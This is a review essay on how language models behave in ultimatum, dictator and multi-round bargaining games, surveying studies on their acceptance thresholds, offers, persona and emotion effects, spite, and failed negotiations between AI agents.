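Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, wrote short descriptions of an ultimatum game over $10 and had several OpenAI models complete them. In one, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text stops just before her decision. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject" for every whole-dollar offer and 10,000 pairs of names.

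Responders simulated with text-davinci-002, the largest model used for this game, almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. Smaller models accepted offers at about the same rate whatever the amount. The names given to the players also affected acceptance. On average, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. The model was predicting what a character in a story would do, so these results are better evidence of what it had learned about people than of how it would bargain for itself.

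In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had pairs of GPT-4 players divide $100 in each of five rounds. He told each player to pretend to be a human who was either selfish or concerned with fairness. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6%, when a selfish responder met a fair proposer, to 17.8%, when a fair responder met a selfish proposer.

Some of those refusals were attempts to get more later. When a selfish proposer faced a fair responder, the proposer raised the next offer by $4.93 on average after a refusal and lowered it by $3.05 after an acceptance. If those averages held for offers of every size, refusing in the first round would earn the responder more in total than accepting whenever the offer was below about $32. By the third round, with only two rounds left, that threshold would fall to about $16. Yet GPT-4 refused most often in the third round. Its explanations suggest that it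 accepted early offers in the hope of better ones and resisted only after the offers had fallen twice.

In 2024 Mei and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT with people in a set of classic economic games. Xie, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), collecting 50 answers from each model in each role. Each model's answers varied much less than people's. As a responder, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would accept no less than $50 out of $100. The newest GPT-4 version they tested was closer to the rational baseline than the older ones.

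### Six models and four sums

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied what models do when they aren't given a character to play. They used four sums, from $10 to $10,000, and varied whether each player was a person or an AI. They asked the model for the lowest share it would accept when the responder was an AI, or, as an adviser, the lowest share the responder should accept when the responder was a person. They asked for offers in the same way, using separate prompts.

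Four sums and four pairings make sixteen situations for each role. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 answers per situation but settled on 50, because the answers varied so little. Each answer came from a fresh session with no memory of the others, and the researchers discarded any that were incomplete or inconsistent. In the version of 30 January 2026, the averages over all situations were as follows:

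| Model | Parameters | Mean minimum acceptable share | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Undisclosed | 0.23% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 46.7% | 62.3% |

GPT-5 mini would accept as little as about two cents out of $10, almost exactly the rational baseline. Mistral's minimum was nearly half. The average minimum that people named in the 1995 study by Straub and Murnighan, about 20%, lies between the two, but none of the six models is especially close to it.

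The offers vary even more. Two of the models offered over 60% on average, which people almost never do. In some cases, a model playing against a copy of itself would fail to reach a deal, even though all six offered more on average than they demanded.

### Higher stakes, and playing for a person

Three of the models accepted a lower minimum share as the sum grew. Each tenfold increase lowered the minimum by 6.6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 5.8 for Gemma and 4.9 for the smaller Llama. It hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had already noted that a model deciding on an offer might immediately accept a large sum, even when the split was unfair.

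The human experiments show a similar trend, but the cause can't be quite the same. A villager in Meghalaya who refused 20% of the largest sum gave up about forty days' wages, while nobody pays the $10,000 in a language model's prompt, whether the model accepts or refuses. The model's lower minimum may come from text about how people treat large sums, or from working out that a smaller share is still a lot of money.

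The larger Llama's minimum rose instead, by 2.7 percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in the amount at stake. The whole rise came from games between two AIs, where Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates put its minimum at about 2% of $10 and about 53% of $10,000. In the other three pairings, its minimum fell slightly. No theory of fairness or spite predicts this pattern, which suggests that a model's answer in one situation is a poor guide to its answer in another.

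Most of the six models set a lower minimum when advising a person than when playing for themselves. DeepSeek's minimum was 11 points lower and the larger Llama's was 10 points lower, while those of Mistral, Gemma and GPT-5 mini differed by about three points or less. The smaller Llama's minimum, by contrast, was 30 points higher when it advised a person. Its minimum was generally at least half and was much lower only when both players were AIs.

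Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models, and found a much more uniform pattern. All five demanded 11 to 26 percentage points more when they acted for a person. All five lowered their minimums as the stakes rose, and their average offers were between 30% and 47%, close to what people offer. None resembled GPT-5 mini or the smaller Llama in the earlier experiment.

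Gu attributes this to training in which people rate a model's answers, and thinks successive rounds of it lead models to behave as if they were human. But a model that behaved that way should demand as much for itself as for a person, so the gap of 11 to 26 points fits his explanation badly. It seems simpler to suppose these models have learned that people care about money and fair treatment, and that an AI needs neither. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

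The wording may also contribute to the gap. Araujo and Uhlig asked what share "you would accept" when the model played for itself and what share "I should accept" when it advised a person. People might also answer these questions differently, since the first calls for a prediction and the second for advice. Someone might admit that she would refuse $2 but advise a friend to take it.

### A model that would refuse its own offer

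DeepSeek's offers show how one copy of a model could refuse an offer from another. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression for proposers, the baseline is an AI dividing $10 with another AI, and DeepSeek offers 54%. When it advises a person instead, the offer drops by 44 points to 10%, so it tells the person to offer the AI $1 and keep $9.

In the regression for responders, DeepSeek's minimum acceptable offer in a $10 game between two AIs is 19.33%. If the proposer is a person, the minimum rises by 7.98 points to about 27%. An AI responder built on DeepSeek would therefore accept no less than $2.73, and would refuse the $1 that DeepSeek had told the person to offer. The refusal would leave both sides with nothing, at a private cost of $1 and a joint cost of $10.

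The same calculation for the other pairings at $10 gives deals:

| Proposer and responder | DeepSeek's offer | DeepSeek's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and AI | 54% | 19% | Deal |
| AI and person | 50% | 13% | Deal |
| Person and AI | 10% | 27% | Refusal |

In the third case, these estimates imply that the person and the AI wouldn't agree at any of the four sums. The offer stays at 10%, while the minimum falls by 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in the sum and is still about 13% at $10,000.

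DeepSeek's predictions about how an AI responder will behave don't match its own answers in that role, so a person who asked it how another copy of DeepSeek would respond would get bad advice. An offer of $1 makes sense if the AI on the other side will take any positive amount; the error is in predicting that it will. Nothing in the experiment required the predictions to match the model's answers as a responder, since each answer came from a separate session. A company that used one model for both buying and selling might still assume that each side would correctly predict the other's responses.

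However, Araujo and Uhlig collected offers and minimums separately and did not run such a game, so the refusal is only inferred from the averages.

### How much the proposers lose

To estimate the money at stake, Araujo and Uhlig compare each offer with the most the proposer could have kept. Suppose the responder accepts any share of at least *m*. The proposer can then keep at most 1 − *m*. If he offers *s*, and *s* is at least *m*, the fraction of that maximum he forgoes is

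(*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If *s* is less than *m*, the responder refuses and the proposer gets nothing. For a human responder, Araujo and Uhlig set *m* at 25%, so the proposer can keep at most 75% of the sum. Offering a person half the sum therefore gives up a third of that maximum, and offering 20% gives up all of it. For an AI responder, they set *m* at the model's own average minimum in the same situation, assuming that a model's best guess about another AI is its own answer.

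In games between two AIs, the forgone share ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for the larger Llama. When models played for themselves against a person, the share was between 60% and 97% for the five models with an estimate. When DeepSeek advised a person playing against an AI, the share was 100%, as the example above implies. Gu reports smaller shares for the consumer models, between 25% and 63%.

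Models incur these losses by offering either too much or too little. The larger Llama forgoes 96% against another AI because it gives away nearly the whole sum. Gemma forgoes 100% when it advises one person bargaining with another because it recommends offers below 10%, which the assumed human would refuse. Readers can't tell from the forgone payoff alone which mistake a model made, and the two mistakes need different remedies.

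Much of the overpaying seems meant to avoid refusal. When models explained their offers, they often described refusal as the main danger and generosity as the way to prevent it. In one case Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give an AI $9, reasoning that this would maximize the chance of getting something. That is poor advice for anyone who wants money, since almost any responder would accept an even split, which would leave the person with $5 instead of $1.

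In a later revision of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) list as one of their three main results that the very generous offers reflect the risk of refusal. In January they had put more weight on training that rewards politeness as an explanation, though they had not compared any model before and after such training.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) provides a way to check the insurance explanation. Ten models divided money in the ultimatum game and in a matching dictator game. A proposer who is generous because he fears refusal should give less as a dictator, and five of the ten models did. DeepSeek-R1 was the clearest case. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and in the ultimatum game it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being turned down.

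The other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave away more when nobody could refuse, which fear of refusal can't explain. The insurance explanation therefore doesn't hold for language models in general, though it may still be right for the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, which Polachek and colleagues did not test.

### Why some of the loss may be good sense

The forgone-payoff measure treats the responder's minimum as known and fixed. Real responders' minimums differ, so a careful proposer offers more to reduce the risk of rejection. In the Slovak experiment, a proposer with 60 crowns to divide did best by offering half. Araujo and Uhlig's measure would count that even split as a loss of a third. DeepSeek advised a person bargaining with another person over $10 to offer about half, which may have been the best advice available.

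At 1,500 crowns, offers of 35–39.5% earned the most, yet the measure would count an offer in the middle of that range as forgoing about 17%. It assumes a minimum of 25%, which is too low for many people and too high for others, and no single figure would fit both groups.

A model that assumes the AI responder is a copy of itself has little uncertainty about which offers the responder will accept. Suppose instead that a proposer knows only that the responder is equally likely to be any of the six models in the experiment, and that each refuses anything below its average minimum. Offering 16.5% would satisfy four of the six and earn the proposer about 56% of the sum on average. Offering 47% would satisfy all six and earn 53%, so the proposer would give up only about three points on average to remove the risk of getting nothing.

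The measure is also sensitive to very small differences between offers and minimums. When GPT-5 mini advised a person dividing $10 with an AI, it offered 1.7% on average, and in the AI's place it asked for at least 0.7% on average. Those averages suggest a deal, yet the measure puts the forgone payoff at 96% over all four sums. Because it compares each offer with the average minimum, most of GPT-5 mini's offers must have been slightly below a minimum of only around 1%. With $10 to divide, a difference of a few cents is then enough to change the result from almost complete success to total failure.

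The larger Llama still negotiated badly, giving away nearly everything. But a better negotiator would not necessarily have earned the money these percentages represent.

### Stated minimums and actual refusals

Most of these figures come from asking models for the lowest offer they would accept. Nobody offered Mistral 30% to see whether it would refuse. With people, asking for a minimum and making an actual offer can give quite different results, and there is no reason to assume that the two methods agree for a language model.

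The more direct method, presenting the model with an actual offer, is easy to use. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a prompt in which a proposer has offered the model a certain number out of 100 tokens with real monetary value, and the model chooses "Accept" or "Reject". Guo's responders also faced actual offers, but he had assigned them a character and they expected further rounds. A researcher can ask the same model for its minimum in one session and make it an offer in another, with no memory carried over, which is impossible with a person. Using both methods on the same models would show how well a stated minimum predicts refusals.

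The models' written explanations can't replace such a test. Araujo and Uhlig found that some described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, which is wrong because a refusal destroys the whole surplus. Others recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, even though the game had only one round. The researchers caution that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its number.

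Five of the six models in their experiment were also small enough to run on a consumer laptop. The two smallest, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had the highest minimum acceptable offers, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-5 mini had the lowest. More capable models may not accept less in general, though. Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any open model in the table, had a minimum of half in Xie and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used different prompts, which may matter as much as size.

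### Prompt wording and the training data

Small wording changes can shift the results considerably. Polachek and colleagues ran their ultimatum game twice, once with an added sentence telling the model to respond as a human would. Seven of the ten models made higher offers with that sentence. Most of those seven were already offering more than the people in Meghalaya, so the added sentence took them further from human behaviour. Polachek and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to the wording rather than drawing on an understanding of what people do.

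Aher and colleagues tried to keep this problem from biasing their results. They revised each prompt until the model nearly always gave a valid answer, "accept" or "reject", and only then looked at which one it chose. This stops researchers from trying different wordings until the model looks human. But it can't show that another equally clear wording would have given the same acceptance rates.

Language models have also almost certainly been trained on descriptions of the ultimatum game. Thousands of textbooks, papers and web pages explain both that a rational responder takes any positive amount and that people often refuse offers below a fifth of the total. A model can therefore reproduce either answer from its training data, and a slight cue in the prompt may determine which. Aher and colleagues acknowledge that the training data almost certainly included descriptions of their experiments,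 so they invented new versions of the other three, but they used the ultimatum game in its standard form.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* reports that GPT-4 played the ordinary ultimatum game roughly as theory recommends, but did not fully adapt when the researchers added a third turn. The extra turn made the second player's counteroffer the real ultimatum, so the opening offer no longer mattered. GPT-4's reasoning sometimes referred to the ultimatum game by name, so it may have been applying that game's familiar solution to a different game. Bargaining experiments in the 1980s showed that people also handle added rounds badly, but people have not memorized the solution to the shorter game.

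Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the models' written explanations that copying published results plays little or no role. Those explanations are weak evidence, because Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn about them and because a model can reproduce a pattern from its training data without mentioning its source. The strange results are better evidence against simple copying, because no human experiment has reported that players give 90% to a stranger or demand half only when both sides are machines and the sum is $10,000.

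### Newer models

The consumer chatbots Gu tested are closer to the systems people used in 2026, but his study is a single-author preprint and relies on stated minimum acceptable offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes games played by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers assigned the players beliefs such as greed, fairness or selflessness, and ran ten games per condition.

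The four models differed in how closely they followed these beliefs. For example, a selfless proposer should have kept no more than 30% of the sum, but the models did not consistently do so. Ten games per condition are also too few to measure a refusal rate precisely, since a model that refused none of ten offers could still have a true refusal rate as high as about one in four. And because every player was assigned an attitude, the games test how well a model acts out an instruction and do not show how low an offer it would accept without one.

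## Since 2023: what changes a model's refusals, and whether any are spiteful

The lowest offer a model accepts doesn't explain why it refuses lower ones. Researchers have therefore tried to change how often models refuse by giving them selfish characters, inducing emotions or having them reason before they answer. They have also looked for spite in games where a model can give up points to reduce another player's.

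A refusal in these experiments has at least three possible explanations. The model may have something like a stable preference, ranking the outcomes the same way whatever the wording. It may be imitating a human pattern learned from its training data. Or it may be following its prompt, in which case a different prompt would produce a different answer.

### Selfish characters and an offer of €8

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters play for €40. Proposers chose between offering €8 and an even split, and every responder was offered €8. The persona prompts drew on the Dark Factor of Personality, a measure of how far people put their own interests ahead of others'. At level 1, the prompt told the model that it rarely harmed others and valued fairness and cooperation above personal gain. At level 5, it told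 the model that it ruthlessly pursued its own interests and might even enjoy others' suffering.

Each model made 1,000 decisions per role at each level, at each of two settings for the randomness of its answers. The choice of setting made almost no difference. The experiment produced over 400,000 decisions, including those from a condition with no persona. The table shows the averages over all 17 models. The acceptance rate at level 2 follows from the other four rates and the overall average.

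| Persona level | Proposers who offered half | Responders who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 17% | 75% |

Proposers became steadily less generous as the persona became more selfish. Acceptance rose until level 3 and then fell.

Averaged over all five levels, the models accepted 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.0% for about 2,000 people who faced the same offer. This match is mostly an accident of averaging. An uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 19.6% of the time, five models accepted every offer at every level, and the other eleven must have averaged about 76%. The 80% also depends on using each persona equally often, although personalities are not equally common in a population. If every model had played the level-3 persona, the average would have been 92%.

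The variation between models affects how much a proposer can expect to earn. An offer of €8 leaves him €32 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts 80% of the time, he earns €25.60 on average, more than the €20 he would get from an even split that nobody refuses. With the uncensored Llama 2 as the responder, he would earn about €6.30 on average from the same offer.

### Why the average hides the effect of a persona

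The analysis by Ferraz and colleagues suggests that personality prompts change how some models respond to offers, although the researchers conclude that the prompts change only how models make them. The persona level by itself explains only 4% of the variation in acceptance, and the choice of model explains 42%. But another 26% comes from personas affecting different models differently. In Qwen 2.5, acceptance fell sharply as the character became more selfish (a correlation of −0.69), while in some other models it rose. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as those of fair and selfish refusers did in the Spanish experiments with people.

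The prompts may have caused some of this disagreement, because they don't make clear how the character would respond to a low offer. A level-1 character might refuse €8 if it values fairness, but accept if it wants to avoid harming others. A level-5 character should accept if it wants money, but could refuse if it enjoys other people's suffering, giving up €8 to deprive the proposer of €32.

The fall in acceptance from 92% at level 3 to 75% at level 5 could therefore reflect spite induced by the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training may make models resist extremely selfish roles. Repeating the level 5 test without the words about suffering would help distinguish the two explanations.

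In a further test with five of the models, the researchers stated each character's view of refusing in the prompt. The level-1 character now believed that leaving greed unpunished encourages exploitation, and the level-5 character believed that €8 is objectively better than nothing. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. This is good evidence that the models follow instructions, but of almost nothing else, because the prompts practically gave them the answer. The clearer prompts also moved all five models further from human acceptance rates.

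It is harder to judge whether selfishness affected the models' refusals as it did people's, because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about people. In the introduction they write that more selfish people accept unfair offers more readily, but in the results they write that more selfish people refuse more often. The human figures they report fit the second statement. If it is correct, the five models matched people quite well before the researchers clarified the prompts, with a correlation of −0.29 compared with −0.31 for people. If the first statement is correct, the clearer prompts moved the models' correlation toward the human one.

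Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test of two proprietary models, with 200 answers per model in each role. GPT-5.1 accepted the €8 every time, whatever its character. GPT-4.1 switched erratically between accepting and refusing from one level to the next. As proposers, both models always offered half at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5, whereas people's behaviour changes much more gradually.

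### Stated reasons that don't match the choices

The models also had to justify each decision in a sentence or two. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at level 1 and 9% at level 5, while "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Responders' language also shifted from fairness to gain, but those at level 5 accepted offers less often than those at level 3, despite using more self-interested language.

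Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models process the persona and reason accordingly, but that something in their training keeps the persona from changing their decisions. This conclusion is doubtful because the prompt asked for the decision before the justification. Unless a model reasoned privately beforehand, it had already decided when it wrote the justification. The justification then had to suit both the decision and the persona, and a selfish character can give selfish reasons for either accepting or refusing. The justifications therefore show that models can write in character, but they are poor evidence of why a model accepted or refused.

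### Assigned beliefs and predictions about the other player

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* also reports 2,700 games in which copies of six older models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, bargained over $10, again with greedy, fair or selfless beliefs. If the responder refused, the same proposer could make another offer, for up to five rounds.

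Two fair players always reached a deal, and two greedy players reached one in 93.7% of games. A player who refuses an offer is certain to give up money only in the last round, so most refusals in these games could be ordinary haggling.

Some responders instructed to be selfless refused offers they had labelled fair. The researchers count this as consistent with a selfless belief, because a selfless player aims for the other player to have more. An instruction to be the opposite of spiteful can therefore also lead to refusal.

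The players usually followed their instructions when they chose a strategy. Greedy proposers chose a greedy one for 896 of 899 opening offers. But they settled for 60–64% of the money on average, although the researchers expected a greedy proposer to take at least 70%. The researchers suspect that training for cooperation softened the behaviour, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

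They also tested prompts based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants. These prompts asked the model to describe its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Asking about both brought the shares that responders accepted 0.25 points closer to the expected range, on the researchers' scale, than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. Giving the proposer a selfless belief rather than a fair one had a much larger effect, moving accepted shares 1.36 points further from that range. The effects of the beliefs largely held up when the researchers allowed for similarities between related games, but most effects of the reasoning prompts did not.

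The expected ranges are the researchers' estimates of how greedy, fair and selfless people would behave. For example, they expect a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%, though a responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer in the last round. A model that comes close to these ranges is following its instructions as the researchers understand them, which may differ from how a greedy person would behave.

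### Sadness, disgust and refusal

People who feel sad or disgusted refuse more unfair offers than people in a neutral mood. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for the same effect in several small and medium-sized open models, mainly Qwen3-4B. The models had to accept or reject 47 offers, which covered every whole-dollar amount below half of sums from $5 to $15.

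The researchers induced emotions in two ways. In priming, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a person with a certain feeling. In steering, they added numbers representing the emotion to the model's internal activity while it wrote its answer. Most models refused more often under sadness and disgust than in the neutral condition. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 was the main exception.

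Priming a model with an emotion can lead it to work out how an emotional person should act. In one example from the paper, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30 while pretending to be angry. It wrote that the user wanted it to act angry, considered which choice would show anger, and answered that it was indifferent. Few angry people would turn down the extra $10. Priming also had exaggerated effects in other tasks, where even mild fear could make the model refuse almost any gamble. A model primed with sadness that refuses a low offer may likewise be acting out a common idea of how sad people behave.

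A steered model can't be obeying the prompt in the same way, because the prompt doesn't mention the emotion. Steering generally had smaller and more gradual effects. The steering results are better evidence that something inside the model connects sadness with refusing. However, Tak and colleagues think the ultimatum results may be so consistent because the training data describe the game and its emotional effects so often. In that case, the models have learned the association from people, and a sadness vector activates it.

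Every offer in the test was also below half, so the results can't show whether sadness makes a model refuse unfair offers in particular or offers in general. A general effect is plausible, since Qwen3-4B refused every gamble that could lose money when the researchers primed it with fear. If a model primed with sadness also refused even splits, its refusals would be weak evidence of spite or a concern for fairness.

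### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason at length before they answer seem less willing to pay to punish others. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o reason step by step or reflect on its answer in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

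Refusing a low offer is also a way to enforce a norm at one's own expense, so a reasoning model should do it less often. Tak and colleagues' results also suggest this. They found that models made more consistent choices when they reasoned first, and that without a stated goal these models tended to maximize expected money, which for a responder means accepting any positive offer.

But reasoning doesn't always bring a model's minimum acceptable offer close to zero. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, a DeepSeek reasoning model's minimum was still well above zero.

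Li and Shirado compare their finding with evidence that people give spontaneously and become greedier when they calculate. The models' behaviour looks similar but may have a different cause. A person who stops to think may notice what she is about to lose. A model that reasons for several paragraphs may also recognize the game and recall the textbook solution. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models often refer to published economic research in their reasoning when a task resembles a well-known experiment. Researchers could separate calculation from recall by using an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs. A model that calculates should still accept, while one that relies on recall would have no known solution to draw on.

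### Giving up points to reduce another model's

An ultimatum game can't distinguish spite from a dislike of being behind, because any responder who faces a low offer is behind. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, used a game in which a model could keep reducing another model's points after it was already ahead. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose one of four options, which gave points to itself and to another model. In one version, the options were as follows:

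| Option | Points for the chooser | Points for the other model | Chooser's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that maximizes only its own points chooses A. Choosing B lowers its score by one point and the other model's by six, which could reflect either a dislike of being behind or mild spite. C and D better distinguish these motives. Moving from B to C gives up two more points to take three more from the other model, and widens a lead the chooser already has. Under Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, this can only lower the chooser's utility.

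The simple spite model from the 1990s gives exact thresholds for these choices, where σ is the value the chooser puts on each point the other model loses. A is best when σ is below 1/6, B when it is between 1/6 and 2/3, C when it is between 2/3 and 3/4, and D when it is above 3/4. Choosing between B and C is therefore close to choosing between keeping a dollar and paying it to destroy someone else's money.

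The models chose three times in each conversation. They first chose without information about who was winning. The researchers then told them they were ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and let them change their choice. Finally, the researchers told them the other model's move, which the researchers had made up, and gave them one more chance to change.

In the version in the table, Llama 4 Maverick began with moderate choices and moved to options that heavily penalized the other model, even when this lowered its own score. In another version, Qwen3-30B started cooperatively, then gave up four points to lower the other model's score after seeing it make an aggressive move. Ramamoorthy and colleagues attribute this to spite, but in the terms used for people it looks more like negative reciprocity, because Qwen3 was responding to an apparent provocation.

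Llama's behaviour is the clearest candidate for spite in any of these experiments, but the timing of its destructive choices suggests it may have been trying to win. It made them after receiving information about the other model's score or move. The prompt also presented the game as an evaluation and kept reporting who was ahead. A model could reasonably take this to mean that it should finish with more points than its rival, and reducing the rival's score is one way to do that.

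The researchers defined a large deficit as one that no available option could make up. If a model understood that it could no longer catch up and still chose D, the wish to win would not explain its choice. Retaliation might still explain it, so the researchers would also need to remove any hostile move by the other model.

### The same choice with two labels

Another version of the game shows how easily a researcher can read a motive into a choice. Option A gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, and option B gave them 4 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time and explained that both sides would gain. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suspect that these ethical explanations hide a competitive aim, because B leaves the chooser ahead. Mistral Small also reliably chose B and talked about fairness, yet the researchers describe it as consistently cooperative.

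All three models chose an option that gave them one point less and the other model five points less. If that choice suggests hidden competitiveness in two of them, it suggests the same in the third. A model might also choose it because it dislikes being behind, or because it mistakes any option with two positive numbers for the cooperative one. Claude argued that option A would put it at a significant disadvantage, although A would have given it the most points.

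The researchers' scores need careful reading for the same reason. The "self-first" score rises when a model gives up its own points, so a high score is evidence of sacrifice rather than selfishness.

The researchers also adapted psychological questionnaires about envy, and again the answers predicted behaviour poorly. GPT-5 mini gave the most envious answers to one questionnaire, averaging 6.3 to 6.7 out of 7. But in the points game it mostly balanced its own score against its lead, and Llama 4 Maverick made the most destructive choices. They acknowledge that a model may report emotions it doesn't have.

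### What equal splits say about spite

Cook and colleagues tested open models in dictator games, where nobody has provoked the model and the other player can't refuse. Most models chose a nearly even split. When the researchers fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to these choices, the models appeared to dislike inequality more than people typically do.

Giving money away in the dictator game is some evidence against a general taste for other players' losses, since a spiteful dictator would keep everything. It is much weaker evidence about refusals. A dictator who gives away half or less never ends up with less than the other player, so the choice can reveal β, the dislike of being ahead, but not α, the dislike of being behind, which governs the response to a low offer. A model with a very high β could accept an offer of one cent, or it could refuse every offer under 40%.

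The models' generosity also depended on how the researchers described the task. Models kept more for themselves when the division was presented as a currency exchange. Switching the description from first to third person also affected the result. Persona prompts had a weaker and less reliable effect, but altering the models' internal activity could push them towards maximizing their own payoff. Tak and colleagues had used a similar method with emotions.

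If β measured a stable dislike of unequal outcomes, renaming the task should make little difference, because the amounts stay the same. Cook and colleagues think the tendencies are structured but can be steered. They add that training rewards models for answers that people like, so a model may have learned to answer with an even split when a question seems to be about fairness. The currency version removes that cue, but it also makes the other person less noticeable, and people might react to that too.

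### Choices that would be better evidence of spite

A model's choices can reveal a preference only if they are consistent. Tak and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage often failed basic tests of consistency. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3, for example, chose between two gambles mostly by the order in which they appeared. A refusal rate from such a model might only reflect whether "accept" or "reject" came first.

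Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B stated inconsistent prices for ordinary objects such as mugs and notebooks. It would pay $7.89 on average to buy one but sell it for $5.17. At those prices, someone could sell it a mug, buy it back and make $2.72 each time. A researcher who knew only one of the two prices could misjudge how much the model valued the mug.

The experiments that separated people's motives for refusing would also work on models. A researcher could offer a model €8 out of €40 in the ordinary ultimatum game and again in an impunity game, where the proposer keeps €32 whatever the model answers. A model that refuses in order to hurt the proposer or reduce inequality should accept in the impunity game. A model that has merely learned that people reject offers of a fifth may refuse in both games, unless it has also learned how people play impunity games.

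To test for spite itself, a researcher would let the model give up some of its own points to reduce those of a player who is neither ahead of it nor unkind to it. The prompt would contain no persona, no ranking and no suggestion that the game is a contest. The researcher would then vary the wording, the order of the options and the story around the payoffs. If the model kept giving up points under all these conditions, its behavior would be hard to explain as obedience or as imitation of a familiar experiment.

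## Since 2024: failed deals between AI negotiators

When two language models exchange offers over several rounds, a refusal usually leads to another offer, and most of these negotiations end in a deal. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much value the two sides lose. Researchers instead compare what the two sides got with what they could have got, and look for the cause of any shortfall.

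### Impasse, delay and wasteful terms

Two agents lose the whole surplus if they never agree, and part of it if they agree late. They can also lose part of it by agreeing on the wrong terms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. In the basic version, the first agent values good A at 2 points a unit and good B at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they get 400 points between them. If they split both goods evenly, which looks fair, they get 300, so they lose a quarter of the possible gain even though neither agent refused an offer.

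Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small Llama models. When the agents negotiated in ordinary language and reached a deal, they got 75% or 76% of the possible points on average, about what even splits would have given them. When they had to use a fixed message format, they always reached a deal and averaged between 76% and 84%.

The same experiment shows how easily researchers can count impasses that never happened. With the smaller model, three of the 30 negotiations in ordinary language seemed to fail. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in clear agreements, which their software had missed because the agent had not written "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. In the third, an agent had made a counteroffer and accepted it in the same message. In an earlier run with cruder software, the measured failure rate was 30%.

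### Failures that rational agents would share

Even rational bargainers sometimes fail to agree when they have private information. Suppose a seller values a lamp at $40 and can name one price. She knows the buyer values it at either $60 or $100, with equal probability. If she asks $59, he will buy, and she gains $19. If she asks $99, he will buy half the time, and she gains $29.50 on average. A self-interested seller therefore asks $99.

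The seller loses the sale half the time, although a price of $50 would have left both of them $10 better off. Neither has made a costly refusal, because the buyer who values the lamp at $60 would lose $39 by accepting, and the seller has chosen her most profitable price. The available surplus averages $40, and these rational players get an average of $30. A researcher who expected them to capture all of the surplus would conclude that they had wasted a quarter of it.

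Better trading rules can't always solve this problem. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own value and can't be sure that a profitable deal exists, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless somebody subsidises the trade or forces one side to accept a loss.

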